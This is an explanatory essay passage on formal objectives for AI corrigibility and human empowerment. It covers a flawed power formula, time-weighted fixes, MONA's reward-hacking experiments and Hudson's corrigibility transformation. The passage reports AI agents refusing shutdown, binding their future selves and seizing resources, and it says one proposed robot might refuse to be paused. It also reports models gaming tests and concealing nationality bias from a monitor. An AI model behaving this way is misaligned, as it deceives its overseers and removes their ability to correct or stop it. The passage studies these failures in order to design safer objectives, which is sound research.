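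In 2025 Harms withdrew the formula for power because of a flaw unrelated to time. The formula defines power as the value, measured by v, of what happens when the person acts on v, minus the value, also measured by v, of what happens when she acts on her real values, v′. An agent can raise this difference by improving the first outcome or by making the second one worse. The second outcome is the one that occurs in ordinary life, where people's actions match their values.

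Some outcomes are bad by almost any values, so the agent can do a lot of harm through the subtracted term even though it sees only v′. Harms had assumed that it could do little, because v is random and the agent doesn't see it. The agent can check whether the person's order matches her real values. If it doesn't, the agent obeys, which makes the first term high. If it does, the agent makes the world as terrible as possible by the widest range of values, which makes the second term very low.

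Alice's dinner illustrates this if we add a rotten dish that scores −100 by any values. Suppose she always orders the favourite dish of whichever values she acts on. With obedient servants, the first term averages about 50 and the second, which is subtracted, about 0, so her power is about 50. Now suppose the servants bring the rotten dish whenever she orders her real favourite, and otherwise bring what she ordered. The second term falls to −100. The first falls to about 0, because a third of the time the favourite by v is also her real favourite. Her power is now about 100, twice what it was with obedient servants, even though every dinner she actually eats is rotten.

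On a larger scale, Harms wrote, the formula gives an agent reason to make itself incorrigible, take over the Earth and turn as much of the universe as it can into garbage, possibly torturing people as well. In 2024 he had noticed a related problem, that an agent could score well by making outcomes that are good by one set of values bad by others, but he called it somewhat worrying and left it for later. None of the researchers who read the essay seem to have noticed the flaw, and Harms found it while working through a toy problem that a reader had asked about. He still thinks corrigibility is the right target, but recommends keeping this formula only as a cautionary tale.

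### What a better measure of power would leave in place

The obvious fix is to drop the subtracted term and maximise E[v(d)] alone. In the dinner example, obedience then correctly ranks first with a score of about 50, while both mind-reading and rotten dinners score about 0. The definition of empowerment also subtracts a baseline, but the agent can't raise its score by lowering that baseline, because nothing it does can change what would have happened under the null policy.

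Harms sees a different danger in the repaired version. If the principal's words are ambiguous, the agent tends to do whatever satisfies the most common simple values. Because more resources would help it serve many values, it might gather power until she clarified what she meant. He also considered keeping the subtraction and comparing her action with one based on another random set of values, but found this even more complicated and no closer to what people mean by power.

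None of the behaviour that made him reject averageCorrigibility depends on the subtracted term. In the hall example, each week's owner gains when the agent does what she asked, and the repaired formula measures exactly this gain, so old orders would still count as much as new ones. The agent would still benefit from refusing shutdown whenever the later principals' gains exceeded the current principal's loss, and ambiguous orders would give it another reason to save resources. The pressure to copy a counterfactual AI comes from sim, so a new definition of power wouldn't affect it.

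One reader suggested that the values in the formula might be read as fairly short-term goals, drawn from a learned estimate of what people tend to want. That would do more to address the problem with time than removing the minus sign. If the owner in week 30 cared only about the next few weeks, her order would not apply to the hall in week 60. The measure would then be close to an event-based one, but it would ignore what people want for the distant future.

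Other measures of human power avoid some of these problems. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* scores an AI's policy by how much a human could influence what that policy will be at one chosen later step, measured in bits of information. If the human can reliably bring about any of four policies, the score is 2 bits. If the AI will behave the same way whatever she does, the score is zero. Being off can be one of the four policies, so obeying a shutdown order needn't lower the score. The score also doesn't include a sum over later principals that could outweigh her. However, somebody has to choose the step, and influence at all other steps isn't counted.

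Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, keep a sum over time. Their robot estimates how many possible goals each human could reach, without trying to learn which goals people have, and adds up a discounted score based on this number. At each step it considers only the power people will have in later states, so an old order doesn't permanently affect the calculation. The order can still bind the robot if the robot has committed to it, because the model then removes every action that would break the commitment. The formula has no similarity term, so the robot has no counterfactual values to copy, but the formula also has no direct penalty for changing what people want.

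The incentive to favour later people is weaker in their model but doesn't disappear. They use a curved scale on which a loss of power at one time matters more than an equal gain at another. For one person and one permitted choice of settings, the score at each step is −1/X², where X is the effective number of goals she can reach. Halving X from 2 to 1 at one step lowers the score by 0.75, and doubling it from 2 to 4 raises the score by about 0.19. Without the discount, X must double at more than four later steps to outweigh halving it at one. If X doubles at 90 later steps, the gains outweigh the loss even with a discount factor of 0.95.

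*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead removes the effect of delay on the robot's choices. Its robot picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the logarithm of long-term human power. A delay subtracts the same amount from every action's score, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. If one action scores 1 bit more than another and the setting for randomness is 1, the robot is twice as likely to choose it, whether the effects come tomorrow or in a century. The robot therefore keeps its reason not to disempower people in the far future. But if those people would be better off with a running robot, it also keeps its reason to refuse a shutdown order today.

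## Giving the present more weight

Harms suggests repairing averageCorrigibility, the average of one score per timestep, by putting most of the weight on "the present" and much less on the past and future. But a policy covers every situation at every step, so it has no present. Harms gives the policy a present by dropping the assumption that the agent simply knows which step it is in. A real machine has to work out the time from clocks, memories and other observations.

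### Weights from a guess about the time

In this version, the agent follows the same rule at every step, and the rule can use only what the agent senses and remembers. Tuesday's agent can act differently from Monday's if it can see what Monday's agent did. If it can't tell the two days apart from what it senses and remembers, it must choose its actions with the same probabilities on both.

The agent holds a probability P(t) that the current step is t, and these probabilities replace the weights of 1/T:

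P(1) × empowerment₁ × sim₁ + … + P(T) × empowerment_T × sim_T

Equal weighting is now the special case where the agent has no idea which timestep it is in. The table shows an agent in the third of five steps. The last column gives the weighted score of an action that adds 10 to the score of the principal at step 3 and subtracts 4 from the score of the principal at each other step.

| What the agent has to go on | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Score of the action |
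|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| A vague memory of earlier steps | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| A fairly good clock | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 8.6 |
| A perfect clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The agent in the first row rejects the action and the other three take it. In Harms's model, the agent acts twice in each step, before and after the principal speaks, so it must also guess which of the two moments it is in.

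An agent that is sure of the time no longer lets old orders outweigh new ones. The community hall becomes a gym in week 31, as soon as the owner asks. The agent shuts down when told to at step 10, because it gives no weight to the 90 later principals, and it spends the fund at the first request. Old orders also stop protecting a principal whose judgement fails, so the agent immediately gives her what she asks for.

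The weights depend on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If its clock got stuck at week 30 and the agent trusted it, the agent would still be running a library in week 60.

### Smoothing and a closer baseline

Harms thought that weighting only the present might be too extreme, and suggested smoothing the weights over nearby steps. Suppose the agent running the hall gives equal weight to the current week and the three weeks on either side. In week 31, the three most recent library orders outweigh the one gym order. In week 33, three gym orders outweigh the one library order still in range, so the hall becomes a gym after a delay of two weeks instead of 30. If the owner had ordered a gym for only one week and then gone back to ordering a library, the hall would have stayed a library.

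Harms hoped that smoothing would make the agent check with its principal, though he called this wishful thinking. This might happen with the fund that can pay for only one project. After the first request, the agent has a reason to wait, because the next three principals could outvote the first. Once she has asked for the same project three weeks in a row, they can't, and the agent can spend the money.

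Smoothing also brings back some resistance to shutdown. If obeying is worth 1 to the current principal and a running agent is worth b to each of the next three, the agent refuses when b is above 1/3. This threshold is still far better than the 1/90 for an order at step 10 under equal weights. If the current step has a weight of 0.7 and its six neighbours have 0.05 each, the agent refuses only when b is above about 4.7.

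Harms's other change is to the baseline for sim. Over a long window, that baseline can include a replacement AI that brainwashes the principal, so he suggests a baseline in which the agent follows its normal policy except at the present moment. In his illustration, a machine has a one in 10³⁰ chance each minute of doing nothing for that minute. The comparison is then with the values the principal would have if the machine froze for a minute, which is too short for anybody to replace it.

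This version can protect her from the propagandist. If one step of inaction would raise her chance of conversion from 10% to 11%, keeping it at 10% gives a sim of about 0.9995, so the agent can build her a fortress when she asks for one.

The drawback is that slow manipulation incurs little penalty. An agent could raise her chance of conversion from 10% to 80% over 70 steps, one percentage point at a time, while keeping every step's sim above 0.999. If she would otherwise have stayed at 10%, a baseline covering the whole period would give a sim of about 0.26. Harms also suggested a smoothed penalty for manipulating past and future principals, which might catch some of this. He offered all these ideas as starting points and did not work out their effects.

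### Binding tomorrow's agent

A reader of Harms's essay objected that an agent serving only today's principal would alter itself to keep doing so. On 6 November, the agent's score depends on how that day's principal judges the whole of history. The agent can foresee that on 7 November it will serve a slightly different principal, and rewriting its goals beforehand would prevent that. The reader added that an agent that cared about nothing after today might be bad at long-term planning.

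Harms first answers that a corrigible agent wouldn't behave this way. It would warn the principal of a possible flaw if she didn't know that tomorrow's agent would stop serving today's version of her. If she already knew, the agent would change nothing, since she could make the change herself.

His second answer comes from the formula. Tomorrow's agent is part of the outcome, so what happens to it depends on the principal's words. The agent will bind itself if her order shows that she wants to overrule her future selves, but not if it shows that she wants the agent to listen to them.

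This works only if orders reveal which of the two she wants. After hearing an order, the agent should weight each set of values by its probability under Q, the fixed distribution over values, multiplied by the chance that somebody with those values would give that order. Suppose Q gives a 1% chance to fanatics who care only about paperclips and 99% to ordinary people who want to stay free to change their minds. A fanatic always says "make paperclips", while an ordinary person says it 1% of the time, because she has many other things to ask for. The probability that the order came from a fanatic is then about 50%. If binding itself would help a fanatic as much as it would harm an ordinary person, this one order brings the agent close to binding itself.

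The principal can protect herself by saying "make paperclips until I tell you otherwise". If a fanatic who values only paperclips would say this just one time in a thousand, and an ordinary person still one time in a hundred, the probability that she is a fanatic falls to about 0.1%. Harms concedes that there is a problem if such fanatics are nearly the only people who would give the shorter order, "make paperclips".

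His reply therefore depends heavily on how she phrases the order and on the agent's model of how people with different values talk. Q's bias towards simple values makes this harder, because "as many paperclips as possible" is simpler than "some paperclips, subject to review". Limiting Q to fairly short-term goals would weaken the objection, because today's principal would then gain little from controlling the agent next year.

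The objection arises because weights that move with the present make the agent time-inconsistent. Suppose the agent knows in week 1 that the owner wants a library in both weeks, but will want a gym instead in week 2. Having her way in week 2 is worth 1 unit of value to each version of her. In week 1, the agent would give up as much as 1 unit to install shelves that nobody can remove. In week 2, it would have given up just as much to keep those shelves out. For an agent with equal weights, the two preferences cancel, so it would give up nothing for either.

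Exponential discounting doesn't remove this inconsistency under an evaluator-based measure, because the week-1 owner still has a view about week 2. If weights shrink by a factor γ for each week's distance from the present, the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's is 1 to γ in week 1 and γ to 1 in week 2. Keeping the ratio at 1 to γ would restore consistency, but the first owner would then outweigh the second forever, instead of each being favoured in turn.

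Some inconsistency is desirable here, since a corrigible agent should change course when its principal does. It is also dangerous, because the present agent can foresee the change and has a reason to prevent it. The agent might be able to do this by stopping its own clock, without rewriting its goals.

### Training one step at a time

Harms's proposal is untested, but researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a related form of short-sighted training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps. An ordinary agent learns such hacks because a later reward reinforces the earlier step that made it possible.

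Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts that link. At each step the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer beforehand. In effect, MONA uses an evaluator-based measure with one term. The future counts only as the person judging the current step foresees it.

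Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps. In the first, Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests on correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of Gemini's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

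After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the reward for its code did not reinforce its choice of tests. It earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times.

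In the second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The data was built so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

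Over five runs, the MONA agents scored close to 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. They had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants, who were marked for acceptance in the data, and doubtfully for English ones. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject and did not learn to conceal it from the penalty.

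The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it optimised. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent never learned to block the camera. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

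In the preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independent researcher Heath (2026) extracted exact figures from the data the DeepMind team released for a version with neural networks. Heath also replaced the ideal approval with predictions from a trained classifier.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
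| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the other two. Heath attributes the 11.9% to too little training. An agent that rarely succeeds at anything has few chances to cheat, so the zero beside it is weak evidence of safety.

Approval has to reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not how it turns out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on results, by letting a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary and scoring the outcome. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would use nationality without detecting it, and the hack returned despite one-step optimisation.

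For the same reason, the self-modification objection is weaker against MONA than against Harms's proposal. Harms's agent gains if later events go as today's principal would like, which gives it a reason to control its later self. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. A MONA agent would rewrite itself only if the overseer would approve, or if it could trick the overseer into approving. The experiments don't show how such an agent would handle conflicting orders, because no principal changed her mind in any of them.

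MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. Each step must therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge. Looking slightly further ahead isn't always an improvement. In one constructed example, an agent that optimises one step ahead happens to find the best path, worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

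Short-sighted training can also make an agent less capable. If the approval measured perfectly how much the best policy could still earn after each action, MONA would find the best policy. If it measured how well an expert would do from there, MONA would do at least as well as the expert. But real overseers miss good ideas as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer would probably not have approved move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks people could probably still detect and correct.

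### Planning ahead while accepting changes

Hudson (2025) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that goals that extend at most one step ahead are often corrigible but perform worse, and that MONA recovers only part of the lost performance. Hudson's alternative keeps the discount factor at zero, so the agent considers only its immediate reward, but sets that reward to the action's predicted long-term value under the original goal.

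By itself, this would preserve the old reasons to resist correction, because an action that prevented people from changing the goal would have a high predicted value. Hudson removes those reasons in three moves:

- The agent may reject any update to its goal, including a shutdown order, at no cost. Paying to block updates then becomes pointless.
- The reward for an action is its predicted value if the agent rejects updates, whether or not it really does. The agent becomes indifferent between rejecting and accepting.
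- A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie.

Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch first carries a penalty of 2, and people are about to tell the agent to stop. The values below assume a bonus of 1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and ignore the order | **10** | 10 |
| Work and obey the order | 0 | **11** |
| Unplug the switch, ignore any order | 8 | 8 |
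| Unplug the switch, obey any order | 8 | 9 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by ignoring the order to stop. If it couldn't, it would do best by unplugging the switch. Under the transformed goal, it does best by working and stopping when told. If unplugging the switch carried no penalty, it would be as good as leaving the switch alone, so Hudson warns that people must attach a penalty to disrupting the channel for updates.

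Under this method, whoever controls the proper channel can replace the goal. If the hall's owner sends an update in week 31, the agent starts work on the gym that week. The method doesn't weigh one version of the principal against another. Hudson contrasts it on this point with the work of Carroll and colleagues, who ask which of a person's changing values should count.

But the prediction assumes that updates never take effect, so the agent plans as if its present goal will last. A robot with 200 steps left would reorganise the mailroom, losing 50 now to gain 1 at each later step, even if people had announced that they would switch it off at the next step. It might also bolt down the library's shelves the week before the owner asks for a gym, if that made the library slightly better. It has no incentive to obstruct her update or to keep her options open. Hudson's claim that the method sacrifices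 no performance is about how well the agent pursues its goal when no update arrives.

The version of *Corrigibility Transformation* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning claims that the transformed goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can. It also claims that they encourage an agent to let people override an action halfway through and discourage it from deliberately modifying itself. In tests, agents in simple grids and language models writing code accepted shutdown and changes of goal. The language models received the method as instructions in the prompt, so their results don't show how a model trained on such a goal would behave.

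### Counting everyone from now on

Heitzig and Potham's robot, which tries to preserve people's power to reach their goals, gives the present no extra weight. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes the general structure of this kind of objective as a series of nested totals. The innermost total combines a person's ability to reach each of her possible goals. The next combines the results for all people at one moment, and another combines the results for every moment from now on. An outer total covers the different ways the future might go.

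Past moments drop out of the calculation, as they do for Harms's agent when it is sure of the time. This is harmless in the model because a person's power at a past moment depends on the situation at that moment and can't be changed now. The measure is event-based in that respect. Heitzig and Potham's constant discount also keeps the relative weights of later moments fixed as time passes, so the weights don't give the robot a reason to constrain its own later choices.

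The drawback is that future people can still outweigh the present person. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to shift power between points in time, as an agent maximising total welfare might, and sometimes to refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They aren't sure this is a fault, since the robot would do it only when it increased people's power overall. They also expect it to ask for confirmation a suitable number of times before making irreversible changes, which is close to what Harms hoped smoothing would achieve. Their evidence is an analysis of simple situations and a learning experiment on a grid, and they call for tests with real people in larger, safety-critical settings.
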